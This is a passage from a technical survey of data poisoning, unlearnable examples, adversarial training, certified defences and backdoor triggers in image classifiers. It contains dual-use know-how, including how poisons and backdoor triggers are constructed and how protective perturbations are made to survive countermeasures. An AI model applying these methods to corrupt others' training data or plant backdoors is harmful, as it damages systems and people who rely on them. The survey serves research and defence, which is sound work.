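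### Wrong-class features or easy shortcuts

In 2022 Da Yu and colleagues proposed that all such perturbations work as shortcuts, meaning patterns that predict the label in training and are easier to learn than the objects in the images. Suppose that each class has its own random pattern, which raises or lowers each of an image's 3,072 values by 8/255. The perturbation then has a length of 0.0314 × √3,072, or about 1.74. If pixel values vary between natural images with a standard deviation of 0.25, the images typically vary by only about 0.25 along the pattern's random direction. The perturbation is about seven times as large as this variation, so even a linear classifier can detect it, although the change to each pixel is faint.

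Experiments confirm that networks learn these patterns. Feng and colleagues tested their victim networks on the perturbations alone, and the networks predicted the correct label for 73% to 95% of them, depending on the data set. Liu and colleagues added perturbations from the training set to randomly chosen clean test images. For four of the methods they tested, the networks predicted the perturbation's label, regardless of the image, in 88% to over 99% of cases.

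This kind of poisoning also works without features from a wrong class. Da Yu and colleagues used synthetic patterns that represent no real class and generated them without training a network. When Liu and colleagues tested this method, generating the patterns for all of CIFAR-10 took 2.5 seconds, and the poisoning reduced accuracy to 23.92%.

Wrong-class features seem to explain why some poisons push accuracy below chance. Accuracy should be near chance if clean test images lack the pattern the network has learned, and below chance if they contain a pattern it learned under another class's label. The 6.25% accuracy and the matching confusions suggest that adversarial poisons contain wrong-class features, whereas the synthetic patterns left accuracy above 10%. Feng and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.25% on MNIST, although with a much larger perturbation budget of 0.3.

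Zhu and colleagues argue that linear shortcuts are an incomplete explanation. They found that linear classifiers trained on unlearnable CIFAR-10 images reached over 30% accuracy on clean test images, while deep networks fell to about 10%. They also found that images altered by adversarial poisoning, or by a method that generates patterns pixel by pixel, were hardly easier for a linear classifier to separate than clean images. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026) describes the class-targeted version of adversarial poisoning as strongly linearly separable, so separability may depend on the version of the attack. A deep network could also learn a shortcut that no linear classifier can detect.

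### Induced linearity

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues suggested that the perturbations work by making deep networks behave more like linear classifiers. They computed perturbations using only a linear classifier, designing each one so that the classifier could predict the label from the perturbation itself while the rest of the image became uninformative. Computing the perturbations for CIFAR-10 took 41 seconds, compared with about 11 hours for class-targeted adversarial poisoning, and they reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 12.77%.

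To test for linearity, they attacked the trained networks with the fast gradient sign method, which works best when a network is nearly linear around the input. With a budget of 1/255, the attack lowered accuracy by 44.4 percentage points for a network trained on half-perturbed data and by 28.0 points for one trained only on clean images. The seven other kinds of perturbation they tested also increased the damage, including adversarial poisoning, which added 25.4 points.

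This is weak evidence for linearity, because the same attack does more damage to a network with larger gradients. Liu and colleagues found that their perturbations generally made networks more sensitive to changes in the input. A network that has learned to detect faint patterns would be more sensitive even if its response to them were highly non-linear. A more direct test would be to measure how far the input can move before the linear prediction fails.

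### Reduced mutual information

Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation based on mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For quantities a and b, it is the average of

log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

where p is probability. If a and b are independent, the ratio is always 1 and the mutual information is zero. Zhu and colleagues estimated it between a network's internal representations of clean and perturbed images.

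| Perturbation | Mutual information | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.712 | 94.45% |
| Random noise | 0.675 | 94.11% |
| Error-minimising noise | 0.640 | 24.17% |
| Adversarial poisoning | 0.587 | 11.21% |
| Pixel-by-pixel patterns | 0.562 | 17.41% |
| Their own method | 0.497 | 9.95% |

Across all the perturbations tested, the rank correlation between the loss of mutual information and the loss of accuracy was 0.78. However, the pixel-by-pixel patterns harmed accuracy less than adversarial poisoning did, even though they reduced mutual information more.

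Zhu and colleagues' own method makes the representations of perturbed images from the same class as similar as possible. If all images of dogs have nearly the same representation, that representation contains little information about any particular image. They proved that, if the representations in each class are close to normally distributed, the mutual information has an upper bound that falls as the spread within each class shrinks.

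The success of this method shows that the measure is useful for designing poisons, but does not establish that lower mutual information ruins training. A network that relies on the added pattern instead of the visible content will represent an image differently once the pattern is removed, so low mutual information may be just another description of the failure. The shortcut explanation is more specific about what the network has learned, and the experiments with swapped perturbations test it directly.

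### When only part of the data is poisoned

All these results come from training sets in which every image is perturbed. Fowl and colleagues also trained on a mix of clean images and images adversarially poisoned at 8/255, and compared this with training on the clean images alone.

| Share of clean images | CIFAR-10, clean images only | CIFAR-10, with poison | ImageNet, clean images only | ImageNet, with poison |
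|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 64.65% | 63.95% |

The poisoned images hardly affected accuracy, but improved it slightly when clean images were scarce. A network trained on both clean and poisoned images probably learns the visible content because only that predicts the label in all of them.

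Liu and colleagues explain this with the gradients of the loss. Let α be the poisoned share, and let ∇L_c and ∇L_u be the average gradients on the clean and the perturbed images. A small training step of size η changes the loss on the clean images by about

−η ∇L_c · [α∇L_u + (1 − α)∇L_c]

If the two gradients are perpendicular, their dot product is zero and the change becomes

−η(1 − α)‖∇L_c‖²

With 80% of the data poisoned, each step therefore lowers the clean loss a fifth as fast as it would with entirely clean data, so the poison slows learning but does not reverse it. Gradient matching, by contrast, succeeds because the attacker aligns the poison's gradient with a harmful one. Measurements by Liu and colleagues support the assumption of perpendicular gradients. In their tests, accuracy collapsed only when the perturbed share passed 80%, whether or not the perturbed images were included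 in training, because too few clean images were left to learn from.

Poisoning part of the data can still be effective if that part covers a whole class. When Liu and colleagues perturbed only one class, accuracy fell mostly on that class. In face recognition, each person is a class, so a few people can protect their photos without everyone else's cooperation. Fowl and colleagues perturbed the images of selected people in a face data set and reduced the recognition of those people from 86% to 8%, while error-minimising noise reduced it to 16%.

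### Protecting personal images

The face experiment reverses the usual roles. The attacker is someone who perturbs their own photos before posting them, and the victim is a company that collects the photos without permission and trains a recognition model on them. The photo owner also has to act first, because they can't change a photo once others have copied it, while the company can choose its training method later.

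Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, survey this kind of protection. They list 48 methods for preventing unauthorised training, including some aimed at image generators, and report only three as evaluated on outside systems. They also found that most tests across the field assume an opponent who makes little or no attempt to adapt.

Routine image processing can make a perturbation ineffective. Face-recognition systems usually find the face in a photo, crop it out and resize it. *Unlearnable Faces* (Oh, Park and Lee, 2026) reproduced this by pasting faces of various sizes into background scenes and training a new network to recognise 50 people from the cropped faces. The network reached 71.1% accuracy with unprotected photos. Error-minimising noise reduced accuracy only to 70.3% when spread over the whole image, but to 25.4% when confined to the face.

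Much of the remaining weakness came from resizing, which blends neighbouring pixels and so removes fine patterns. Oh and colleagues therefore included the cropping and resizing when they calculated the perturbation. At every PGD step, the stand-in model received only the processed face, so the gradient favoured patterns that would survive. The share of the perturbation's energy in the coarse patterns that resizing preserves rose from 33% to 93%, and recognition fell to 2.3%, close to the 2% expected from guessing. The test still assumed that the company would train its network from scratch.

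### Compression, augmentation and purification

Someone who suspects that images carry perturbations can try to remove the perturbations. In 2021 Fowl and colleagues found that adversarial training restored much of the lost accuracy, while smoothing the images, adding noise and applying several common augmentations (random alterations of the training images) restored little of it. Later work found remedies that need less computation. Liu and colleagues measured the following accuracies on clean CIFAR-10 test images.

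| Treatment of the training images | Clean images | Adversarial poisoning | Error-minimising noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops and flips | 91.45% | 19.11% | 24.82% |
| The same, plus blending pairs of images | 93.87% | 20.30% | 48.26% |
| The same, plus conversion to grayscale | 88.84% | 19.38% | 89.15% |
| JPEG compression, quality 70 | 89.74% | 64.80% | 44.15% |
| JPEG compression, quality 30 | 87.67% | 84.01% | 70.94% |

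JPEG compression discards fine detail that people barely notice, and much of the perturbation lies in that detail. Converting images to grayscale removes error-minimising noise almost completely but has no effect on adversarial poisoning. A company that does not know which method an owner used may therefore need to try several treatments.

Stronger augmentation works against more kinds of perturbation. A 2023 method called UEraser makes several randomly altered versions of each training image and trains on the one with the highest loss. A shortcut keeps the loss low, so the alterations have probably removed the shortcut from a version with a high loss. In October 2026 Dang and colleagues tested UEraser on six kinds of perturbation. It restored accuracy to between 83.88% and 90.21%, including 88.39% for adversarial poisoning, compared with 91.93% when the same procedure was used on clean data.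 Their own method, which uses gradients to learn the alterations, did worse than UEraser on all six.

Purification uses a generative model to rebuild each image without the perturbation. *FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested D-VAE, which passes images through a network that can retain only limited information. D-VAE restored accuracy to between 88.95% and 91.77% for four older kinds of perturbation, compared with 93.29% for clean images.

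Cai and colleagues' own perturbation, FUSE, resists most of these treatments. While computing it, they repeatedly removed a random band of coarse or fine detail from the perturbation and required the rest to work alone. Networks trained on the resulting images reached 9.41% accuracy with no countermeasure and 12.23% after D-VAE. When the researchers filtered out fine detail and applied JPEG compression, accuracy was 25.41% at quality 50 and 54.56% at quality 10. Nobody designed these countermeasures for FUSE, so it is unknown how well FUSE would resist a company that studied it first.

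### Pretrained models

A company can also get around the protection by starting from a model that already recognises objects. Li and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on protected CIFAR-10 images and found that most existing perturbations lost much of their effect. With one method, a ResNet-18 reached 10.67% accuracy when trained from scratch and 82.72% when pretrained, compared with 84.10% for a pretrained network fine-tuned on clean images. With error-minimising noise, accuracy was 16.42% from scratch and 61.82% with pretraining. As they replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones, the protection gradually returned.

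The early layers seem to matter most. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) froze some of a ResNet-18's four pretrained blocks and trained the rest on protected images. With the pixel-by-pixel patterns, accuracy was 12.41% when they froze the last two blocks and 79.27% when they froze the first two. They argue that early layers trained on natural images pass on natural shapes and filter out the artificial patterns. If the early layers can change, they can learn to respond to those patterns.

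Li and colleagues tried to restore the protection with BAIT, a method that alternates between two steps to give each class a pattern strong enough to override what the image shows.

1. Update a pretrained model on the perturbed images with their correct labels.
2. Add each class's pattern to images of other classes, and adjust it so that the model assigns them to the pattern's class.

BAIT reduced the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.40% on CIFAR-10 and 20.77% on CIFAR-100, where guessing would give 1%. Heavy JPEG compression (quality 10) raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy to 68.08%.

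Models pretrained on much larger datasets are harder to mislead. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the last part of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images was 79.21% before fine-tuning and 90.52% after fine-tuning on clean images. When the fine-tuning images carried each of five older kinds of perturbation, accuracy was between 89.63% and 90.49%. With FUSE it was 86.24%, still seven percentage points higher than before fine-tuning, although the perturbations were meant to make the images useless for training.

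## Adversarial training and the guarantees available against both attacks

JPEG compression, augmentation and pretraining each undo some protective perturbations but fail against others. Adversarial training began as a defence against evasion, but it also provably limits the effect of a wide class of poisons. It does not guarantee that any particular prediction will survive an attack. Other methods do, but each guarantee covers changes to either the input or the training data, not both.

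### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that give a low average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for parameters that still give a low loss after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each example:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues framed adversarial training as a min-max problem. The inner maximization is an evasion attack on the current model, and the outer minimization is training as usual. Since no one can solve this problem exactly for a deep network, training alternates between the two parts.

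1. Take a batch of training examples with their correct labels.
2. Run PGD against the current network to find a damaging perturbation for each example.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and take one step in the parameters that lowers the loss on the perturbed examples.
4. Discard the perturbations and go on to the next batch.

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum can be computed exactly, because the worst ℓ2 perturbation of size ε lowers the score by ε times the length of the gradient. In the tilted-boundary example, the scores x₁ and x₁ + 100x₂ both equal 1 at the input (1, 0), so the ordinary loss is about 0.31 for both and ordinary training does not favour either boundary. With ε = 0.5, the worst-case scores are 0.5 and about −49, and the losses are 0.47 and 49. Adversarial training therefore strongly favours x₁ alone, whose boundary is 100 times further from the input.

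Adversarial training also keeps moving the boundary after ordinary training has almost stopped. The classifier 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 gives the positive example (2, 2) a score of 4, where the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the score has a magnitude of only 0.018. With a perturbation budget of 0.5, the worst-case score is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, and the gradient is ten times as large. With a budget of 0.9, which exceeds the example's margin of 0.8, the worst-case score is −0.5. Multiplying all the parameters by ten would lower the ordinary loss but change the worst-case score to −5, raising the worst-case loss. Scaling the parameters can't bring the worst-case loss below about 0.69, so reducing it further requires moving the boundary more than 0.9 away from the example.

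A small ℓ2 attack with budget ε raises the loss by about ε times the gradient's length, so adversarial training in effect penalises steep gradients, as Granziol (2026) points out in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*. The approximation is rough for larger budgets. At the point (2, 2) with a budget of 0.5, it gives a loss of 0.06, while the true worst-case loss is 0.20.

The main drawback is computation. Each PGD step needs a gradient, so training against a K-step attack takes roughly K times as much computation as ordinary training. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, replaced the PGD search with a penalty on the network's response in a few sensitive directions, which they computed from its weights and the units active for each input. On MNIST, the penalty took about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. The resulting networks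 matched those trained against 40-step PGD for perturbations up to 1.2% of the image's ℓ2 length, but did worse for larger ones.

### Why the perturbations have to be recomputed

In both adversarial training and adversarial poisoning, a network learns from adversarial examples with correct labels. Adversarial training makes the network robust, while poisoning ruins its accuracy on clean images. The outcomes differ because adversarial training updates the perturbations as the network learns, whereas poisoning fixes them in advance.

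Suppose a poisoner sets the feature x₂ to 0.01 in every class A example and to −0.01 in every class B example, although x₂ is unrelated to the class outside this training set. Ordinary training gives x₂ a large weight because it predicts the training labels perfectly.

Now train adversarially on the same data, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02. If the weight w₂ is positive, the inner attack subtracts 0.02 from x₂ in class A and adds 0.02 in class B, so the pattern points to the wrong class. If training responds by making w₂ negative, the next attack adds 0.02 in class A and subtracts it in class B, and the pattern is again misleading. For a class A example, x₂ contributes

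0.01w₂ − 0.02|w₂|

to the worst-case score. This is negative for any weight other than zero, so the best weight is zero. With a budget of 0.005, the contribution is 0.01w₂ − 0.005|w₂|, which is positive whenever w₂ is positive. The network would then still learn the planted pattern.

A perturbation stored in a data set stays the same as the network changes. A developer who computed adversarial examples once and reused them throughout training would give the network a fixed pattern to learn, much as a poisoner does.

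### Robust accuracy and its price

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly and the attack finds no adversarial example within the budget. Robust accuracy therefore also roughly measures margins. A value of 0% at 8/255 means that every correctly classified test image is within 8/255 of the boundary. Crawford and colleagues measured margins more directly and found that adversarial training roughly quadrupled the size of the perturbation needed to alter shared features.

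The public leaderboard RobustBench tests networks with AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD with an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary and one that only queries the network. The table shows selected results for CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Network | Normal accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
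| Best entry listed without extra or synthetic images | 86.10% | 58.09% |
| Best entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best entry is a network from Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed first. They trained it on an additional 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the number in the original training set. The gap between the last two rows fits Schmidt and colleagues' argument that robust learning needs much more data, although the leading network is also larger. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the best network on RobustBench has a normal accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

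Robustness usually lowers accuracy on normal inputs, as in the earlier two-feature example, because the network stops using evidence that is useful but fragile. Papers on robust networks rarely report the same architecture's accuracy with ordinary training, so *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected those figures for networks on the leaderboard. Where no figure had been published, it used one from a closely related architecture. The accuracy losses below are averages in percentage points.

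| Data set and budget | Robust networks | Average normal accuracy | Cost, all matches | Cost, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Only two robust networks beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. Adversarial training may lower accuracy more than these averages indicate, since many of the robust networks had extra or synthetic training images. However, the averages include old and weak entries, and the leading CIFAR-10 network loses much less accuracy.

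Two RobustBench entries avoid much of the loss in normal accuracy by combining an ordinary network with a robust one. Both have a normal accuracy of about 95.2%, with robust accuracies of 68.06% and 69.71%, but the operator has to run two networks.

### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists, so robust accuracy measured by running attacks is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. A better attack may lower the measured figure.

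A defence can make an attack fail without moving the boundary much. Suppose a developer rounds x₁ and x₂ to the nearest 0.1 before computing 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10. The score is now constant within small squares, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD has no direction to follow and stays near where it started, which makes the classifier look robust. But an attacker can follow the gradient of the original formula instead and cross the boundary at almost the same distance as before. Researchers call this false robustness gradient masking. Johnson and Rim cite a survey of defences from a single conference, which found that most relied on gradient masking and failed once attackers took it into account.

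The leaderboard records several corrections of this kind. MeanSparse, a method that adds an operation to the leading network, appeared to raise that network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. When attackers replaced the operation with a smoother approximation while computing gradients, the figure fell to 73.10%, slightly worse than without MeanSparse. Another network, which contained a component based on differential equations, dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% after attackers used perturbations computed on the network it was built from. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 have normal accuracies of about 90% and robust accuracies below 2%.

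Durgule recorded full PGD runs on small networks trained to recognise clothing and found that the number of steps before the label changed distinguished weak adversarially trained networks from strong ones better than the loss curves or the steadiness of the gradient did. Those two measures looked similar even for networks with very different robust accuracies.

### Adversarial training on poisoned data

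Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved that adversarial training also limits correctly labelled poisons. The core of the argument is short. Let x be a clean image and x′ its poisoned version, and suppose the poisoner moved it by at most ε. Then x is also within ε of x′, so it is among the images that the inner attack may consider when it starts from x′. The worst loss it could find there is at least as high as the loss on x. Averaging over the data gives

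loss on clean data ≤ worst-case loss on poisoned data

Adversarial training lowers the right-hand side, which is an upper bound on the left-hand side. The victim doesn't need to know which images the attacker altered, or how.

The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct and the victim's budget is at least as large as the poisoner's, measured in the same norm. The bound is useful only if training achieves a low worst-case loss and the network generalises from its training images to new ones. A budget that is much too large makes the worst-case loss high and the bound uninformative.

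Tao and colleagues tested six poisons on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and used the same budget for adversarial training. They also tried training with random noise of the same size. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean test images.

| Poison | Ordinary training | Random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% |
| *Learning to Confuse* | 15.76% | 17.10% | 82.84% |
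| Each image pushed towards a wrong class | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% |
| Each image pushed towards its own class | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% |
| One adversarial pattern per class | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% |
| One helpful pattern per class | 13.58% | 14.37% | 83.18% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% |

With adversarial training, no poison lowered accuracy by more than 2.4 points compared with clean data. Almost all the remaining loss was the drop in accuracy that adversarial training normally causes. Random noise hardly helped because it rarely reverses the planted pattern.

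The proof requires a defensive budget at least as large as the attacker's, but smaller budgets often worked better in practice. For poisons of ℓ2 size 0.5, the best budget was about 0.1 against random patterns, 0.25 against perturbations tailored to each image, and 0.4 against the other class-wide patterns.

The budget also has to cover the part of the input that contains the misleading pattern. Tao and colleagues used a data set in which each image is a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. Either part predicts the label, but ordinary networks use only the digit. Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training with changes of up to 0.3 anywhere in the image, but their networks still used only the digit. Tao and colleagues allowed changes of up to 1 in the digit and none in the photograph. Their networks learned to use the photograph and were still about 90% accurate when the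 digits were randomised, compared with about 49% for ordinary networks.

Backdoors generally fall outside the theorem. A white square changes a few pixels by far more than 8/255, and in many backdoor attacks the poisoned images also have wrong labels. Tao and colleagues cite experiments in which adversarial training made backdoors stronger. Granziol tried a related defence, a penalty on the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input:

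average of [ L + (κ/2)‖∇ₓL‖² ]

A larger κ made backdoors less successful on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, especially when combined with random crops and flips, which did little on their own. But every increase in κ lowered normal accuracy.

### Perturbations designed to survive adversarial training

People who want to protect their images from unauthorised training have reason to look for perturbations that survive adversarial training. In 2022 Shaopeng Fu and colleagues computed unlearnable examples against a model that was being trained adversarially. In 2023 Rui Wen and colleagues pushed each image's representation away from the centre of its class, so that images in the same class no longer clustered together.

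Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, tried to make the labels harder for any classifier to predict. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier. If 70% of images with a certain appearance are of cats, even the best classifier misclassifies 30% of them. Zhang and colleagues estimated this error by comparing each image's representation with those of nearby images, then used projected gradient steps to move images towards other classes. With a budget of 8/255, the estimated error on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.06 to 0.25.

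A network trained normally on the perturbed images was 28.12% accurate, compared with 95.12% for one trained on clean images. Adversarial training raised accuracy on the perturbed images to 74.5%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 21.5% below the result for the original images, but their baseline appears to be ordinary training. Adversarial training on clean images reached only 85.18% in the 2021 experiments. If it lowered accuracy by a similar amount here, about half the shortfall was unrelated to the perturbations.

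The result does not contradict the inequality proved by Tao and colleagues. If the perturbations bring the classes closer together, the worst-case loss on the poisoned data will probably stay high, and the inequality then gives only a weak guarantee. The word "provably" in the title has a narrower meaning than it may suggest, because the theorem guarantees only that the procedure will not lower the estimated Bayes error, not how badly a trained network will perform.

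Unlike most earlier perturbations, these also lowered accuracy when the perturbed images were mixed with clean ones. Training on the clean half of CIFAR-10 alone gave 91.16% accuracy, and adding the perturbed half reduced it to 69.68%. A victim who could identify the perturbed images would therefore do better to discard them.

### A certified radius and a certified number of training points

Even after adversarial training, a stronger attack might still succeed against a given image. A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the classifier's prediction for that image.

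Randomised smoothing certifies a prediction against changes to the input. The operator adds random noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the most common class has probability p_A, and the runner-up has probability p_B. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

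(σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can change the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32.

A flat boundary shows where the formula comes from. If the boundary is 0.32 from the input, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 crosses it 10% of the time, because 0.32 is 1.28 standard deviations. Moving the input 0.32 towards the boundary would make the two answers equally likely. By the theorem, no classifier with the same probabilities is easier to fool than one with a flat boundary.

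This radius of 0.32 covers a change of only about 1.5/255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker move the image more than five times as far. More noise can increase the radius, but it also makes images harder to classify. The operator estimates the probabilities from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

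Voting certifies a prediction against changes to the training data. The developer splits the data into separate parts by a fixed rule, trains one model on each part, and uses the class with the most votes as the prediction. A training point belongs to only one part, so inserting or removing it can change at most one vote.

Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 for class A over class B. Inserting or removing one training point can change at most one vote, so after 19 insertions or removals A still wins by at least 51 to 49, but 20 could produce a tie. Altering a point amounts to removing one and inserting another, which can change two votes, so A is guaranteed to win after up to nine alterations. These guarantees hold whichever points the attacker chooses, with any content and any labels.

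| | Randomised smoothing | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may change | The input | The training data |
| What must stay fixed | The trained classifier | The input |
| Certificate in the example | Any ℓ2 change shorter than 0.32 | Any 19 points inserted or removed |
| Main cost | Many noisy copies for each prediction | Many models, each trained on less data |

Neither certificate implies the other. Smoothing calculates its certificate from the probabilities of a classifier that has already been trained. If a poisoned training set makes that classifier answer B on 90% of the noisy copies, the calculation gives the same valid radius of 0.32, within which the certificate guarantees the attacker's wrong answer.

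Voting limits how many models a poisoned point can influence, but all 100 models receive a perturbed input. Because the models have learned the same task from similar data, an adversarial example is likely to transfer between them and could switch far more than 20 votes without any poisoning. Adding more models would raise the number of training points an attacker needs to poison, but would not by itself widen any model's margin.

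### Certifying an ordinary training run

Voting can take a lot of computation. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier MNIST experiment that used 3,000 models and took about 20 hours. Each model had labels for an average of only 20 of the 60,000 training images. The paper's own method instead certifies a single model trained in nearly the usual way.

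Interval propagation certifies networks against evasion by passing a range of values for every pixel through the network and calculating a range that must contain each class's score. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no perturbation within the pixel ranges can change the answer. The calculated score ranges can be much wider than necessary, so developers usually train networks specifically to keep them narrow. RobustBench lists such a network from 2020 with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 32.64%, so the proven bound was almost exact, but its accuracy on unperturbed images was only 44.73%.

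*Abstract Gradient Training* also keeps a range for every parameter during training. Suppose a batch contains 100 examples, the poisoner controls two, and the developer clips every gradient to between −1 and 1. Changing two gradients can move the batch average by at most 2 × 2/100 = 0.04. With a step size of 0.1, a parameter can end the first step at most 0.004 from its clean value. At the next step the parameters are already uncertain, so the gradients of the clean examples become ranges too, which widens the parameter ranges further. After training, the method certifies a prediction if every combination of parameters within the ranges gives the same class.

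The ranges soon become too wide for large networks. For MNIST, Sosnin and colleagues compressed each image to 32 numbers and considered only flipped labels. The calculation took seconds, but voting gave stronger certificates in every case they compared. For retinal scans, they trained a small convolutional network on clean data, then retrained only its final layer on batches of 6,000 images, half of them from a new, possibly poisoned class. The certified accuracy remained above that of the original network until the attacker could mislabel about 600 images per batch. For a network that predicts steering angles, they also retrained only the last few layers.

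The retinal network also shows that a poisoning certificate guarantees little against evasion. Even with no poisoned training data, certified accuracy fell below 50% when the attacker could change each input value by 0.009 at test time.

Exact calculations are possible for very small problems. On 128 points in two dimensions, with one flipped label and a ten-parameter model, interval propagation took 2.2 seconds and produced ranges with a total width of 339.7. The exact method, which writes the whole training run as a single optimisation problem, reduced the width to 15.3 but took 54 minutes. It keeps track of how quantities depend on one another, whereas interval propagation treats each as if it could take its worst value independently.

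In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues added the test predictions to the same optimisation problem. Solving it gives the most damaging attack and a proof that no other attack does more damage. They tested single-layer linear models on data sets with 80 to 320 training points. For label flips on 100 points, a solver with a one-hour limit could prove the optimum only for up to five flips. With more flips, it still gave a valid upper bound on the damage, but not necessarily the exact maximum. The existing approximate methods certified no predictions on these data sets. The certificates assume fixed starting weights and a fixed order of examples, so they apply to one training run.

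All these certificates cover an attacker who chooses the poison before training. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, consider a model that keeps learning and an attacker who watches it and adapts. Let θ be the current parameters, θ′ the parameters after the next update, and ℓ(θ) the harm that the attacker wants to maximise. For any function λ, the average harm in the long run is at most the largest value of

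E[λ(θ′)] + ℓ(θ) − λ(θ)

over all parameters and all points that the attacker could submit. The bound works because the rises and falls in λ cancel out over time, leaving only the average harm. The difficult part is finding a λ that makes the bound tight.

One can do this by hand for a simple running average. Suppose the average moves a fraction η of the way towards each new point z, giving θ′ = (1 − η)θ + ηz. Honest points average zero, and a share ε of the points comes from an attacker who can submit values up to 1. If the harm is measured by θ, choosing λ(θ) = θ/η cancels every term containing θ, leaving at most ε. An attacker with 5% of the data can therefore hold the average no higher than 0.05 in the long run, whatever strategy they use. This is close to the limit of 0.053 that Kloft and Laskov found for their anomaly detector. So far, Bose and colleagues have worked out practical certificates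 only for estimating averages and for linear classifiers with two classes.

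## Attacks that alter both the model and its inputs

An attacker who can both poison the training data and alter inputs can make a smaller change to each than either attack would need alone. For example, the classifier 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 gives the input (2, 2) a score of 4. Moving the input 0.4 units towards the boundary, half its margin, lowers the score to 2. Poisoning that shifts the constant from −10 to −12.5 then lowers the score to −0.5, so the answer becomes B. Neither change would have been enough alone. The combined attack also relabels fewer other inputs. Shifting the constant to −15, as in the earlier example, relabelled every input that had scored between 0 and 5, whereas this smaller shift relabels only those between 0 and 2.5, so the input (3, 1), which scored 3, now keeps its label.

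### Backdoors and their triggers

Backdoors are the clearest combination of the two attacks. The attacker adds a trigger pattern to some training images and usually labels them all as one target class. As *DeBackdoor* (2025) explains, the model learns the trigger as a strong feature of that class. When the attacker later adds the trigger to an input, the model predicts the target class regardless of what else the input shows.

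The first such attack, BadNets, used a small patch as its trigger. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks*, give the example of a sticker that makes a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit. Other triggers cover the whole image. A blended trigger mixes a faint picture t into the image x:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αt

With α = 0.1, no pixel changes by more than a tenth of the brightness range. The WaNet attack warps the image slightly, and some attacks compute a different trigger for every image.

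A linear classifier shows why a backdoor is hard to notice. Add a third input, x₃, that is 0 in all natural data, and suppose the attacker plants examples with x₃ = 1 and the label B. Training might then produce the score

3x₁ + 4x₂ − 20x₃ − 10

Every natural input keeps its old score, so accuracy on clean data does not change. Setting x₃ to 1 lowers any score by 20, so the model classifies every class A input with a score below 20 as B.

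Pang, Shen and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Tale of Evil Twins* that a backdoor trigger acts like a universal perturbation, a single change that fools a model on most inputs. An evasion attacker has to search for such a change in a finished model, whereas a poisoner picks the change first and trains the model to respond to it.

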